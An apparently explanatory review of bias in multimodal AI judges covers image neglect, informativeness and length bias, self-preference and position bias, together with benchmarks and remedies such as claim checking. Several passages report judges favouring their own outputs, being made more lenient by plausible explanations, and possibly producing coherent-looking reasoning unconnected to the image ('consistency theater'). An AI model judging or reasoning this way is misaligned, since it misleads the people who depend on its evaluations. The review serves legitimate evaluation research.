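# Reducing bias in multimodal AI judges: claim checking, rubrics, judge panels and trained critic models

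## What is a multimodal judge, and what does it mean to call it biased?

A multimodal judge is an AI model that evaluates the output of other AI models on tasks that involve images. It is usually a general-purpose vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images as input) prompted to grade answers. Researchers also use the terms "MLLM-as-a-judge", "VLM-as-a-judge" and "generative reward model" for much the same thing.

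Developers turned to such judges because the alternatives are poor or expensive. Older automatic measures look for exact matches with a reference text or for similar wording, and *MLLM-as-a-Judge* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) argues that these miss much of what makes a free-form answer good. Human grading is better, but *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) offered its expert graders $250 an hour.

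### Input and output

A judge receives a prompt, usually with an image, and one or more responses. In pointwise judging, the judge scores a single response. Lee, Park and Im (2026) write this in *MM-JudgeBias* as f(Q, I, R) = y, where Q is the query, I the image, R the response and y a whole number from 1 to 10. Other studies use a scale of 1 to 5. In pairwise judging, the judge picks the better of two responses to the same prompt, and some set-ups allow a tie. In a few studies, the judge also ranks a longer list of responses.

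If the task is to create or edit a picture, the judge compares pictures instead of text. *MJ1* (Kumar, Feng and Tang, 2026) defines the pairwise task so that the prompt and both responses can each contain text and images.

*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a pairwise judgment that goes wrong. The image shows a park bench, and the question asks for the name of the park. Answer A states that the name is not visible. Answer B gives a name and falsely claims that it is inscribed on the bench. Human annotators chose A, but the judge, given the same image, answers and grading instructions, chose B. When asked the question directly, the same model answered that the image does not reveal the name. The model could extract the relevant fact from the image but did not base its verdict on it. A pointwise judge would receive A and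 B separately and might, for example, give A 5 out of 10 and B 8.

The grading instructions may contribute to the problem. A common prompt asks the judge to consider accuracy, helpfulness, relevance, depth and level of detail. Zou and colleagues point out that, of these, only accuracy requires the judge to look at the image.

### What developers do with the verdicts

The most visible use of judges is to score benchmarks. Open-ended questions often have no answer key, so benchmark makers have a judge grade every response and publish the average, or the rate at which one model's responses beat another's. The quality of the judge therefore limits the quality of the benchmark. Many benchmarks adopted OpenAI's GPT-4o as their evaluator, but *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) found that it chose the same response as human experts in only about 60% of the paper's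 pairs, where random guessing would give 50%.

Judges also produce training data. A developer samples two responses to a prompt and has the judge pick the better one, which creates a preference pair. Direct preference optimization (DPO; Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) trains a model on such pairs by raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the other. It needs no separate reward model, and it gives more weight to pairs that the model currently ranks differently from the judge. If the judge in the park example had labelled the pair, DPO would have made the false name more likely.

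The third use is as a source of reward during reinforcement learning, where the judge scores responses the model generates during training. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes, the model writes a group of responses to one prompt, and the training algorithm compares each response's reward with those of the rest of the group. Responses that do better than their group become more likely and the others less likely. Because the group provides the baseline, GRPO doesn't need a second network to estimate how good a response ought to be. A constant error in the judge's scores cancels out within the group, but an error that favours some responses over others, such as a bonus for length, does harm.

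Developers can use both methods to train the judge as well. The output to reinforce is then a verdict that matches the human label.

### Kinds of bias

A multimodal judge is biased when its verdicts are systematically affected by something that should not affect them, or when it neglects something that should. Five forms of bias recur in the literature on multimodal judges. A judge with position bias tends to favour a response because of where it appears in the prompt. Length bias means that the judge tends to favour the longer response regardless of quality, and informativeness bias means that it tends to favour the more detailed response even when the detail is false. A judge with self-preference bias tends to rate its own outputs more highly than their quality warrants. Image neglect means that the judge gives nearly the same verdict whether or not it receives the right image.

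Length and informativeness overlap, since detail takes up space, but a response can also be long because it repeats itself, and a short one can contain a specific false name. Zou and colleagues define informativeness as how richly an answer goes beyond a minimal reply, and they measure length bias and informativeness bias separately. A judge that is told to ignore length, or is given responses rewritten to be equally long, can still reward false detail.

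Self-preference is hard to establish because a strong model may score its own responses highly when they are in fact good. *Beyond the Surface* (2025), a paper on text-only judges, raises this objection to earlier measurements and compares the judge's scores with "gold" judgments that stand in for the true quality of each response. Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, raise the same problem for image captions. They also widen the definition to include a judge favouring the captions of a related model. They hypothesise that a model writes text to which it assigns high probability, and that judges tend to overrate text to which they themselves assign high probability. A judge with the same weights as the writer, or similar ones, would then overrate the writer's captions.

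Image neglect is the only form of bias on this list that consists of ignoring something, and a judge can have it and still perform respectably. Kumar and colleagues describe a judge that does better than chance even though its scores would hardly change without the images. Fluency, length and formatting often correlate with quality, so a judge can get many pairs right from the text alone.

Lee and colleagues add a useful test of whether a judge is sound. The score should fall when a researcher replaces the image with a black rectangle or an unrelated picture, but stay the same when the researcher changes only the image's look and not its content. A judge is unstable if its scores change in both cases, and it is probably not using the image if they change in neither.

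### Bias, random error and agreement

Most papers report a judge's agreement, the share of its choices that match human preference labels, and often call it accuracy. Agreement can be low because the judge cannot read a chart or count objects, or because the human labels are doubtful. Some of the errors may also be random, meaning unrelated to any feature of the responses.

Chen and colleagues ran the same judgments six times to measure how much verdicts vary by chance. GPT-4V, OpenAI's vision model at the time, gave the same verdict in more than half of the runs for 67.5% of pairwise comparisons and 41.8% of rankings. Repeating a judgment and taking a majority vote reduces this variation but does not remove bias, because the same cause acts on every run. Hu and colleagues tried voting with up to nine runs per pair and gained roughly one percentage point with several GPT and Gemini models,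 and nothing measurable with the open-weight Qwen3-VL models. Most of these judges' errors were therefore probably not due to chance, although the experiment cannot separate bias from inability.

This invented example illustrates how bias differs from agreement. Suppose a test contains 200 pairs of responses. Human labellers preferred the more detailed response in 100 pairs and the plainer one in the other 100. A judge that is not unduly swayed by detail should agree with them about equally often in both halves, so the gap in agreement between the halves is a measure of informativeness bias. The table compares an original judge with three possible successors.

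| Judge | Agreement where the detailed response is better | Agreement where the plainer response is better | Overall agreement | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 40% | 60% | 40 points |
| Successor A | 90% | 50% | 70% | 40 points |
| Successor B | 100% | 40% | 70% | 60 points |
| Successor C | 75% | 65% | 70% | 10 points |

All three successors gain ten points of agreement. Successor A is better at the task in general, perhaps because it reads images more accurately, but its bias is unchanged. Successor B gained its ten points by relying more on detail. Only successor C is less biased, and readers couldn't distinguish the three from a paper that reported only overall agreement.

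Agreement can also change while the judge stays the same. If the detailed response were the better one in 140 of the 200 pairs instead of 100, the original judge would score 68%. Zou and colleagues showed this effect with real data. In the benchmark from *MLLM-as-a-Judge*, the less informative response was the right choice in only 32% of pairs, and the judges they tested scored above 65%. When they removed pairs until the less informative response was right in half of those left, the same judges fell to around 55%.

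An average can hide position bias in the same way. Hu and colleagues present every pair in both orders and count the two verdicts separately, so a judge that always picks the first response gets exactly 50%. Position bias therefore lowers a judge's score, but the score doesn't show that position bias is the reason. A judge could score 75% by being right in both orders on three-quarters of the pairs and wrong in both on the rest, or by being right in both orders on half the pairs and following position on the other half.

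### Four benchmarks for judges

To measure agreement, researchers need collections of responses with trustworthy labels. Four of them recur in work on multimodal judges.

MLLM-as-a-Judge, a benchmark by Chen and colleagues, starts with 4,414 image-instruction pairs from 14 datasets, which include captioning, mathematics and infographics. Six models wrote the responses, and six of the paper's authors provided the human judgments by scoring the responses, choosing between pairs and ranking them.

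*VL-RewardBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,250 preference pairs, of which 749 concern hallucination (statements about things that are not in the image), 318 reasoning and 183 general requests. For the hallucination and general pairs, the researchers kept only cases that four small models consistently misjudged, then had people verify the labels. This selection makes the benchmark deliberately hard, and a small model can score well below 50% on it.

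Multimodal RewardBench contains 5,211 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected response, in six areas: general correctness, general preference, knowledge, reasoning, safety and visual question answering. Yasunaga and colleagues distinguish pairs in which only one response is correct, which make up most of the benchmark, from preference pairs, in which both responses are correct or both are incorrect and the label records which one people liked better. A judge that rewards detail may do well on the preference pairs, because people can legitimately prefer a more detailed response, but badly on the other pairs, where the more detailed response may be incorrect.

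Multimodal RewardBench 2 (MMRB2), from Hu and colleagues, extends the idea to models that produce images. It has 1,000 pairs for each of four tasks: generating an image from text, editing an image, writing a sequence of mixed text and images, and reasoning about images. For the first three tasks, the researchers discarded pairs on which almost all of nine judges gave the same verdict. Human annotators agreed with one another about 95% of the time on the pairs that remained. Researchers still use the benchmark, for example in *RubricRM* (2026), which tests judges for image generation and editing.

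### The remedies in outline

Some attempts to reduce bias change only the judging procedure. Kumar and colleagues have the judge describe the images, split each response into claims and check the claims against the description before scoring. Zou and colleagues have the judge correct the candidate answers, then compare the originals with the corrected version. A rubric, a written set of scoring criteria, limits what may count towards the verdict. *RubricRM* applies rubrics to generated and edited images. Koyama and colleagues combine the scores from a panel of judges, reasoning that different models may favour different responses.

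Other attempts to reduce bias change the judge's weights. A critic model is a model trained specifically to judge, generally on a broad collection of human or machine verdicts. Training can also target one specific fault, as in *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026). One way to do this is to train on counterfactual pairs, two responses that differ only in a single deliberate error, so that neither length nor style can explain why one is better.

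## How is the bias measured, and how large is it?

Researchers measure the bias of multimodal judges in two main ways. One is to change part of the judge's input and check whether the verdict responds as it should. The other is to divide a benchmark into pairs where a suspected bias would help the judge and pairs where it would hurt, then compare agreement in the two groups. Both methods show large biases in most of the judges tested, but the best judges do much better than the rest, and a few of the measures overstate the problem.

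### Changing the input and checking the score

MM-JudgeBias, Lee and colleagues' benchmark, tests pointwise judges. Its 1,804 samples draw on 29 existing datasets, including photographs, charts, tables, app screens and medical scans. To get questions that nobody could answer without the image, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro write three new ones per image. Twelve annotators picked the best of the three for each image and rejected it if it could be answered without the image. Three models of differing strength then wrote the responses.

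The judge scores each response twice from 1 to 10, once with the original input and once after the researchers have changed the question, the image or both. The response stays the same. There are nine kinds of change. Five remove or replace something the judge needs, and four add or alter something irrelevant. Each kind has about 200 samples.

Each group has its own formula. If y is the original score and ŷ the score after the change, then for a single sample:

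bias-deviation = max(y − ŷ, 0) / (y − 1)

bias-conformity = 1 − |y − ŷ| / max(y − 1, 10 − y)

Bias-deviation applies where the score should fall. It is the drop as a share of the largest possible drop. Rises count as zero, and responses that initially scored 1 are left out because they cannot go lower. Bias-conformity applies where the score should stay the same. It is 1 minus the ratio of the score's change, in either direction, to the largest possible change. Higher is better for both, and the published figures are averages over samples.

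Suppose a judge scores a response 8 before the change and 7 after it. The score dropped by one point out of a possible seven, so bias-deviation is 1/7, or 0.14. The largest possible change in either direction is also seven points, so bias-conformity is 1 − 1/7, or 0.86. The one-point drop is a poor result if the researchers blacked out the image, but a good one if they only brightened it. Bias-deviation is a strict measure because full marks require a drop to 1. A judge that halves its score from 8 to 4 when the image disappears gets only 0.57.

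The table shows the average for all judges, along with two well-known models. The first five rows are bias-deviation and the next four are bias-conformity.

| Change to the input | The score should | All judges | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black rectangle in place of the image | fall | 0.287 | 0.912 | 0.192 |
| Question deleted | fall | 0.317 | 0.278 | 0.211 |
| Question deleted and image blacked out | fall | 0.547 | 0.988 | 0.200 |
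| Unrelated question | fall | 0.976 | 0.982 | 1.000 |
| Unrelated image | fall | 0.516 | 0.955 | 0.296 |
| Description of the image added to the question | stay | 0.856 | 0.936 | 0.911 |
| Unrelated image added to a text-only task | stay | 0.905 | 0.947 | 0.961 |
| Look of the image altered | stay | 0.835 | 0.889 | 0.867 |
| Words from the question printed on the image | stay | 0.874 | 0.933 | 0.908 |
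| Average of the nine | | 0.679 | 0.869 | 0.616 |

Nearly all judges detect when a response answers a different question, which they can do from the text alone. They are much worse at detecting a missing or wrong image. In one sample, the response adds up numbers along a spiral in the picture. GPT-5.1 gave it 10 out of 10 both with the picture and with a black rectangle in its place, and in the second case its written feedback still confirmed the order of the numbers on the spiral. In another sample, the researchers replaced a financial report with a photograph of elephants. Qwen3-VL-30B described the image as unrelated but wrote that this did not affect the task.

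Lee and colleagues tested 26 models, four of them both with and without extended reasoning. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro tied for the highest average score, 0.869, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 with reasoning at 0.858. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored lowest, at 0.539, and the critic models scored between 0.540 and 0.647. Reasoning usually helped, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored only 0.815 without it. The exception was Qwen3-VL-8B, which scored 0.655 with reasoning and 0.738 without. General ability is a poor predictor of these scores, since OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.1 are strong reasoning models but both scored below 0.7.

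A judge that gave every response the same score would still average 0.444, because it would get 0 on the first five changes and 1 on the other four. GPT-5.1's average of 0.616 is closer to that baseline than to Gemini 3 Pro's 0.869.

Some of the supposedly harmless changes can also alter the correct answer. The researchers change the look of an image by adjusting its colour, sharpness and similar qualities and adding one geometric change, which can be a mirror image or a half-turn. One sample in this group asks for the slope of a line on a grid, and mirroring the grid would reverse the sign of the slope. A judge would be right to lower its score here, but the benchmark would penalise it.

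Another objection is that the judge has to give a score from 1 to 10 even when any score would be arbitrary, such as when the question and the image are both missing. Lee and colleagues therefore repeated the test on three judges, but let them answer "N/A" and left those answers out of the averages. The overall average fell from 0.612 to 0.595 for GPT-5 mini, from 0.660 to 0.607 for the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-8B, and from 0.647 to 0.605 for the critic model LLaVA-Critic-7B. They took these small changes as evidence that their original test was valid.

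The detailed figures support the researchers on image neglect, but less so on the rest. GPT-5 mini abstained in 87% of cases where both the question and the image were missing, and in 52% of cases where only the question was missing. Abstaining is a good answer in these cases, but it earns no credit if the researchers leave those cases out. If every abstention on the first five changes counted as a full reaction, GPT-5 mini's overall average would rise to about 0.74. But it abstained in only 9% of cases where only the image was missing, and in 4% where the image was an unrelated one. Even with full credit for abstentions, its result for the missing image would rise only from 0.11 to about 0.20. GPT-5 mini could abstain in these cases but rarely did, so the forced score doesn't explain why it neglects the image.

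Lee and colleagues also ran smaller checks for biases already known from text-only judges. They asked five judges to choose between a response and a copy padded with redundant sentences, and separately tested whether the judges kept their preference when two responses swapped places. The judges were more vulnerable to padding than to order. Judges also tended to score their own responses higher than other models' responses, but this comparison doesn't control for response quality.

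### How much the image contributes

A missing or unrelated image is an unusual situation. In ordinary use the judge has the right image, and the question is how much it helps. Zou and colleagues measure this for pairwise judges with a simple subtraction:

image reliance score = agreement with the image − agreement without it

On the MLLM-as-a-Judge benchmark, GPT-4o agreed with human labels on 66.45% of pairs with the image and 65.46% without it. The difference, its image reliance score, is about one percentage point. On VL-RewardBench, its score is 3.2 points. None of the six judges tested gained more than 2.9 points from seeing the image on the first benchmark or 4.0 on the second, and two did slightly better on the first without it.

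The image reliance score reflects the net change in accuracy when the image is removed. If removing the image turned a tenth of the verdicts from right to wrong and another tenth from wrong to right, the score would be zero, even though the image had affected a fifth of the verdicts. A low score therefore means that the judge benefits little from the image, not necessarily that it ignores the image.

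A judge that reaches 65% without the image must be getting its verdicts from the text. To test whether it relies on informativeness, Zou and colleagues had GPT-4o label the more informative answer in each pair. GPT-4o did not receive the image for this task, and its instructions were to consider helpfulness, relevance, depth and detail but not correctness. The researchers then divided the pairs according to whether human annotators had preferred the more informative answer or the less informative one:

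informativeness bias = agreement where the more informative answer is better − agreement where the less informative answer is better

For GPT-4o on the MLLM-as-a-Judge benchmark, this difference is 85.3% − 26.3% = 59 percentage points. Random guessing would score 50%, but GPT-4o chose the wrong answer in almost three-quarters of the pairs behind the 26.3% figure, so something biased it towards that answer.

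GPT-4o's overall agreement falls when the benchmark is evenly split, because GPT-4o agrees much less often on pairs in which the less informative answer is better. Those pairs make up 32% of the original benchmark, which gives an overall agreement of 0.68 × 85.3% + 0.32 × 26.3%, or about 66%. With an even split, it is 0.5 × 85.3% + 0.5 × 26.3%, or about 56%.

Part of the 59 points could be length bias. To test this, Zou and colleagues had GPT-4o lengthen the shorter answer in each pair with repetition and wordiness, but no new information. They kept only the pairs whose answers then differed in length by at most five words. The table shows the results for three judges on the MLLM-as-a-Judge benchmark.

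| Judge | Agreement, more informative answer better | Agreement, less informative answer better | Informativeness bias | Bias with lengths equalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 26.3% | 59.0 points | 44.6 points |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 82.2% | 29.3% | 52.9 points | 40.2 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.9% | 39.3% | 40.6 points | 33.7 points |

About three-quarters or more of the bias remains for each of these judges. Across four judges and both benchmarks, the remaining bias ranges from 26 to 45.5 points. Length therefore doesn't explain all of the bias, but the remaining figure may be a little too high. Padding makes an answer worse to read, and the padded answer was usually the less informative one, so a judge that penalizes repetition would be more likely to reject it.

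A smaller bias doesn't always mean a better judge. Phi-4-multimodal has an informativeness bias of 29.5 points, about half of GPT-4o's. It was right in 39.1% of the pairs where the less informative answer was better, almost the same as Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its bias is smaller than Gemini's because it did worse on the other pairs, getting 68.6% right.

The image partly counteracts the bias. When Zou and colleagues removed the image, informativeness bias grew by up to 18.6 points. Image reliance was also consistently higher for pairs in which the less informative answer was better, where a judge most needs to check the facts.

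All of these measurements depend on GPT-4o's labels for informativeness. Human annotators checked 100 pairs from each benchmark and agreed with 91% and 94% of the labels. Random labelling errors would mix the two groups and make the bias look smaller than it is. The results for GPT-4o are less reliable because its mistakes as a labeller might coincide with its preferences as a judge. But the bias is also large for Llama and Gemini, so this overlap cannot be the main explanation.

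Humans have zero informativeness bias under this definition, because the researchers treat their choices as correct in both groups. But people can also be impressed by detail, as Zou and colleagues acknowledge. They found so many mistakes in the human labels that they corrected them by hand before running their tests. For a picture of a long row of flags, the annotators had preferred an answer that counted 27, but the researchers thought it better to say that there were too many to count, since the true number was clearly much higher. A correction like this moves a pair from one group to the other. The tests therefore measure how far a judge departs from the corrected labels, which rest on the researchers' judgment.

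GPT-4o's 26.3% may also reflect weak vision rather than bias. The usual grading instructions ask for depth and detail, so a judge that fails to spot the error in the more detailed answer has a legitimate reason to prefer it. Such failures could produce much of the gap. Zou and colleagues argue against this explanation with examples like the park bench, in which the judge answers the question correctly when asked directly. These examples show that a judge can prefer the wrong answer even when it can answer the question correctly itself, but they don't measure how often this happens.

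### Misreading the image and failing to use it

*Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* estimates how often the bias occurs, using counterfactual pairs based on the MLLM-as-a-Judge benchmark. In each pair, one response is correct and the other is a copy in which a model has changed a visible fact, such as the colour, number or position of objects, while keeping the reasoning and style intact.

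The judge makes an error if it gives the false response a score at least as high as the correct one:

score(false response) ≥ score(correct response)

The researchers also ask the judge the original question about the image directly. If it answers incorrectly, they attribute the error to "insufficient perceptual capability", meaning that it misread the image. If it answers correctly, they attribute the error to "response anchoring", meaning that it could identify the relevant fact in the image but relied on the response's description instead.

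They tested two judges before any training of their own. Flex-Judge-VL-7B is a judge whose makers trained it only on text examples.

| Judge | Misread the image | Answered correctly but misjudged | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 14.0% | 16.4% | 30.5% |
| Flex-Judge-VL-7B | 9.4% | 14.1% | 23.5% |

Each judge could answer the question in more than half of the cases it misjudged. Weak vision is therefore part of the problem, but on these figures a judge with better vision would still make many of the same mistakes unless it also used what it saw.

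A second comparison supports the same conclusion. The judges recognized the better response more than 80% of the time when the false response contained both faulty reasoning and a false visual claim. Their accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points when only the visual claim was false. Judges can catch faulty reasoning from the text alone.

The split between the two kinds of error is approximate. A judge may answer the direct question correctly by luck or from general knowledge, which would overstate how often it detected the relevant fact. Equal scores count as errors too, although a tie is a milder failure than scoring the false response higher. Both judges are small, with about seven billion parameters, so the proportions may differ for larger models.

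Researchers can also leave the response alone and edit the image so that a false claim becomes true. A judge that uses the image should then change its verdict. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*, define a measure for this:

verdict grounding score = share of verdicts that change after the edit − share that change after a harmless re-encoding of the image

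Subtracting the second term removes changes unrelated to the content. Khanbayov and Kurban point out that people can misread a low score, which may mean either that the judge ignored the image or that it looked at the image but missed the edit. To distinguish the two, they recommend testing whether the judge, given the unedited image, scores a correct chain of reasoning higher than a copy with one false visual claim. This is nearly the same comparison as in the counterfactual pairs above. A judge that cannot see the image could pass at most half the time, because the text alone doesn't reveal which claim is false.

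Under some simplifying assumptions, the two tests together show how many edits the judge missed:

share of edits missed = detection rate − verdict grounding score − share of verdicts that change after re-encoding

The main assumption is that the image affects the verdict only through whether the judge's reading of one visual fact matches the claim in the response. An edit counts as "missed" if the judge never perceived it, or perceived it but overrode it because of what it expected to see. GPT-4o, for example, had an average detection rate of 0.65 and a grounding score of 0.43. Missed edits account for 0.13 of the 0.22 difference, and oversensitivity to re-encoding accounts for the other 0.09.

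In the most extreme case, Llama 3.2 Vision detected the false claim in all 22 items in a set of science questions but had a grounding score of zero. Anyone who looked only at that score would conclude that the model made no use of the image. The set is small, but in the two larger datasets the grounding score was also below the detection rate for all nine judges.

The objection matters most for subtle edits. It is a much weaker defense of judges' results on MM-JudgeBias, because a judge with working vision is very unlikely to miss that an image is completely black. A judge that notices a large change may also still miss a small one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.86 without reasoning and 0.91 with it on the unrelated images in MM-JudgeBias, but averaged only 0.50 in Khanbayov and Kurban's detection test. A test with the wrong image can therefore make a judge look more reliable at checking individual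 facts than it is.

### Results for newer judges

Developers have released newer models since most of these tests, so the figures for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash are a poor guide to how a current judge would do. Khanbayov and Kurban added one newer judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash, in August 2026. It had the best averages of the nine judges, with a detection rate of 0.87 and a grounding score of 0.70, compared with 0.65 and 0.46 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. It still missed an estimated 14% of the edits.

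Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a larger test of recent models in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*. They show a judge an image, a question and a candidate answer, and ask whether the answer is correct. Then they add an explanation that supports the answer and ask again. Using the same answer both times avoids a weakness of comparing two groups of pairs, where one group may be harder than the other.

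The main set has 96 wrong and 84 correct answers to questions about charts, medical images and pictures that tend to provoke hallucinations. GPT-5.4 mini wrote all the answers and explanations. Some explanations were ordinary justifications, and others were the step-by-step reasoning that the model produced along with the answer. The table gives the share of wrong answers that each judge rejected.

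| Judge | No explanation | Ordinary justification | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.5% | 67.7% | 63.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 40.6% | 33.0% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.4% | 27.1% | 27.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 28.1% | 38.5% | 34.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 43.8% | 26.0% | 18.8% |
| Average of all 14 judges | 42.4% | 29.7% | 28.6% |

When wrong answers came with an explanation, judges rejected them less often, by about 13 percentage points on average. Deliberately persuasive arguments, written with 41 different techniques, had about the same effect as an ordinary justification. One judge accepted 36–39% of the wrong answers it had called "definitely incorrect" once they came with a plausible explanation, but only 10% when the explanation contained nothing about the question.

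Overall accuracy barely registered any of this. It fell from 58.3% to between 56.4% and 56.7%, because the judges also stopped rejecting many correct answers. Cai and colleagues separate the two effects with signal detection theory, a method for distinguishing how well someone can tell two things apart from how readily they say yes. If W is the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects, C the share of correct answers that it rejects, and z the function that converts a share into a position on the normal curve, then:

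ability to distinguish = z(W) − z(C)

strictness = ½ × [z(W) + z(C)]

Explanations mostly made the judges more lenient. The judges' average strictness fell by 0.39 to 0.45, while their average ability to distinguish right from wrong rose by 0.04 to 0.09, which is too little to rule out chance.

The open-weight models were affected most, with their rejection rate for wrong answers falling by about 20 points on average. Four of the six proprietary models dropped by between 4 and 13 points. Even without an explanation, GPT-5.4 mini rejected just 17.7% of the wrong answers, the lowest figure of all. It had generated those answers, so it may have been biased towards its own output or repeated its original mistakes when judging them.

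Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna were the exceptions. Luna was better at telling right from wrong answers when it had explanations, but on a separate dataset the explanations misled it too. Explanations had little effect on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the 14 models, it was the best at rejecting wrong answers that came with explanations, but it accepted more than a third of the wrong answers when they came without explanations.

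## Does checking a response claim by claim make the judge use the image?

A judge can often answer a question about an image correctly and still prefer a response that gets it wrong, as the park bench example showed. Claim checking tries to prevent this by replacing one broad question about the whole response with many narrow questions about the image. There is good evidence that this improves verdicts in some settings, but less evidence that it makes the judge rely more on the image. Some ways of combining the claim verdicts can also introduce a length bias.

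### Splitting a response into yes-or-no questions

In *RLAIF-V*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used an early version of the method to build preference pairs without human labellers or a proprietary judge. They call its three steps divide, conquer and combine.

In the first step, a language model receives the question and the response and rewrites the response's factual content as atomic claims, short statements that can each be checked against the image with a yes or no. The model is instructed to make each claim self-contained and to leave out opinions. In the second step, a language model turns each claim into a question, so that "The clock reads around 11:20" becomes "Does the clock read around 11:20?" A vision-language model, the verifier, then receives the image and the question. The researchers record the probabilities it assigns to "yes" and "no" and count the claim as rejected if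 "no" is more likely.

The third step adds up the rejections:

score = −(number of rejected claims)

A response with two rejected claims scores −2, and one with none scores 0. For each prompt, the researchers pair responses with different scores, label the higher-scoring one as better, and keep at most two pairs.

The verifier answers questions about single claims instead of grading the whole response, so length, fluency and plausible explanations are unlikely to sway it. Cai and colleagues found that plausible explanations make judges more lenient. One source of bias remains because the question still suggests an answer, and a verifier that tends to answer yes will accept too many false claims.

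If the better response in each training pair usually comes from a person or a stronger model, a model trained on the pairs may learn to imitate that writer's style instead of becoming more accurate. Yu and colleagues therefore use what they call "deconfounded" sampling, drawing all the candidates from one model with the same prompt and settings and varying only the random seed. The better and worse responses then tend to share a style, although two samples can still differ in length or wording.

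To test the idea, they replaced the preferred responses with human-written ones. The model trained on those pairs hallucinated objects in 25.7% of its image descriptions, compared with 10.1% for the model trained on deconfounded pairs. This supports the sampling method, but it shows only what a model learns from the pairs, not whether the labels were right.

### How good are the labels?

In a separate test, Yu and colleagues asked human evaluators whether they agreed with the labels. The evaluators agreed with 96.7% of the pairs when the verifier was LLaVA-NeXT 34B, an open-weight model. When the labelling model instead gave each response a single overall score, agreement was 66.7%. A smaller verifier, OmniLMM 12B, reached 90.0% with claim checking. Agreement was 92.3% for VL-Feedback, a dataset labelled by GPT-4V.

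The 30-point difference is impressive, but agreement was measured more generously than in other studies. An evaluator "agreed" if they judged the method's preferred response at least as good as the other, so ties counted in the method's favour and random labels would score above 50%. The sample may also have been small, since 96.7%, 90.0% and 66.7% match 29, 27 and 20 pairs out of 30. Even with only 30 pairs, the gap between claim checking and overall scoring would be hard to attribute to chance.

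The two methods also measured different things. The overall score covered helpfulness as well as trustworthiness, with a long prompt listing several criteria, while claim checking covered only factual errors. Some of the improvement may come from this narrower goal rather than from splitting the response into claims. Yu and colleagues also don't report agreement separately for pairs in which the better response was less detailed, so the test can't show how much informativeness bias fell.

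Claim-level scores also track human ratings well for video and audio. Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning*, had models answer questions about videos and cite the segments that support each statement. Their scoring system first separates sentences that describe something visible or audible from sentences that only draw conclusions. It then splits the first group into atomic claims, replacing pronouns with names, and checks each claim against the cited segments. Its scores correlated at 0.84 with scores based on human annotations, compared with 0.59 for the next-best model judge. However, the human annotators followed the same three stages, which probably favours this system.

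### Writing down observations first

Kumar and colleagues fit the whole process into a single answer from the judge, which compares two responses in five stages:

1. Observations: the judge describes the images in the prompt and in each response.
2. Claims: it lists the verifiable claims in each response.
3. Verification: it marks each claim as consistent or inconsistent with the observations.
4. Criteria: it compares the responses on a list of criteria for the task. For image editing, these are following the instruction, preserving the rest of the picture, image quality and the quality of any text in the image.
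5. Scores: it gives each response a whole number from 1 to 10, with no ties.

The observations come first because vision-language models pay less attention to the image as their text gets longer, according to studies that Kumar and colleagues cite. An ordinary judge gives its score after a long analysis, when the image has the least influence. A judge that describes the image at the start can refer back to the description in later stages. Kumar and colleagues also cite evidence that a model that invents objects in a long caption will correctly say they are absent when asked about them directly.

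Before further training, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B judged 500 pairs from each of two parts of MMRB2, using both the structured prompt and a prompt that just asked it to compare the responses and choose the better one. The structured prompt raised agreement from 62.4% to 66.2% on image editing and from 53.4% to 55.1% on reasoning.

These gains amount to 19 more correct verdicts out of 500 for editing and eight or nine for reasoning. Chance could easily account for the reasoning gain, and perhaps for the editing gain too. The new prompt also added observations, claims and a list of criteria all at once. To test the explanation about attention, researchers would need to keep all five stages and change only their order. For reasoning tasks, the criteria include depth, completeness and helpfulness, so the prompt could even lead the judge to reward detail.

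### Real, shuffled and blank images

Kumar and colleagues ran a second experiment on the same untrained model to test whether its verdicts depended on the images. They gave it the correct images, images from other pairs, or a blank grey square. They measured accuracy and also consistency, to check for position bias. After the judge had finished, they swapped the two responses, along with the labels "A" and "B" in its notes, and had it write only the last two stages again. A consistent judge still prefers the same response, which now has the other label.

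Consistency was highest with the correct images, lower with the grey square and lowest with the wrong images. Accuracy was close to chance with both the grey square and the wrong images. The researchers suggest that a model with no image invents observations that may happen to fit the responses, whereas a model with the wrong image accurately describes a scene that conflicts with them.

The result shows that the verdicts depended on the images, but not that the chain was the reason. Kumar and colleagues ran this test only with the structured prompt, so we don't know how much the images mattered under the ordinary one. Half of the tasks were also image editing, where the responses are themselves pictures, so any judge that couldn't see them would do little better than guess. A more informative test would calculate Zou and colleagues' image reliance score with each prompt, on pairs of text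 responses.

Kumar and colleagues acknowledge another weakness, which they call "consistency theater". A judge could pass the swap test by writing observations, claims and verdicts that fit together but have nothing to do with the image. They consider this difficult but don't rule it out. They later trained the judge to be consistent, which is a separate remedy.

The observations may also be biased, since the judge writes them with both responses already in its prompt. Lai and Huang (2026), in *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?*, studied a similar problem in question answering. They paired 499 pictures that contradict common sense with false sentences describing what one would normally expect. The model first described the picture. In a second call, it received the description and the false sentence, then answered the question.

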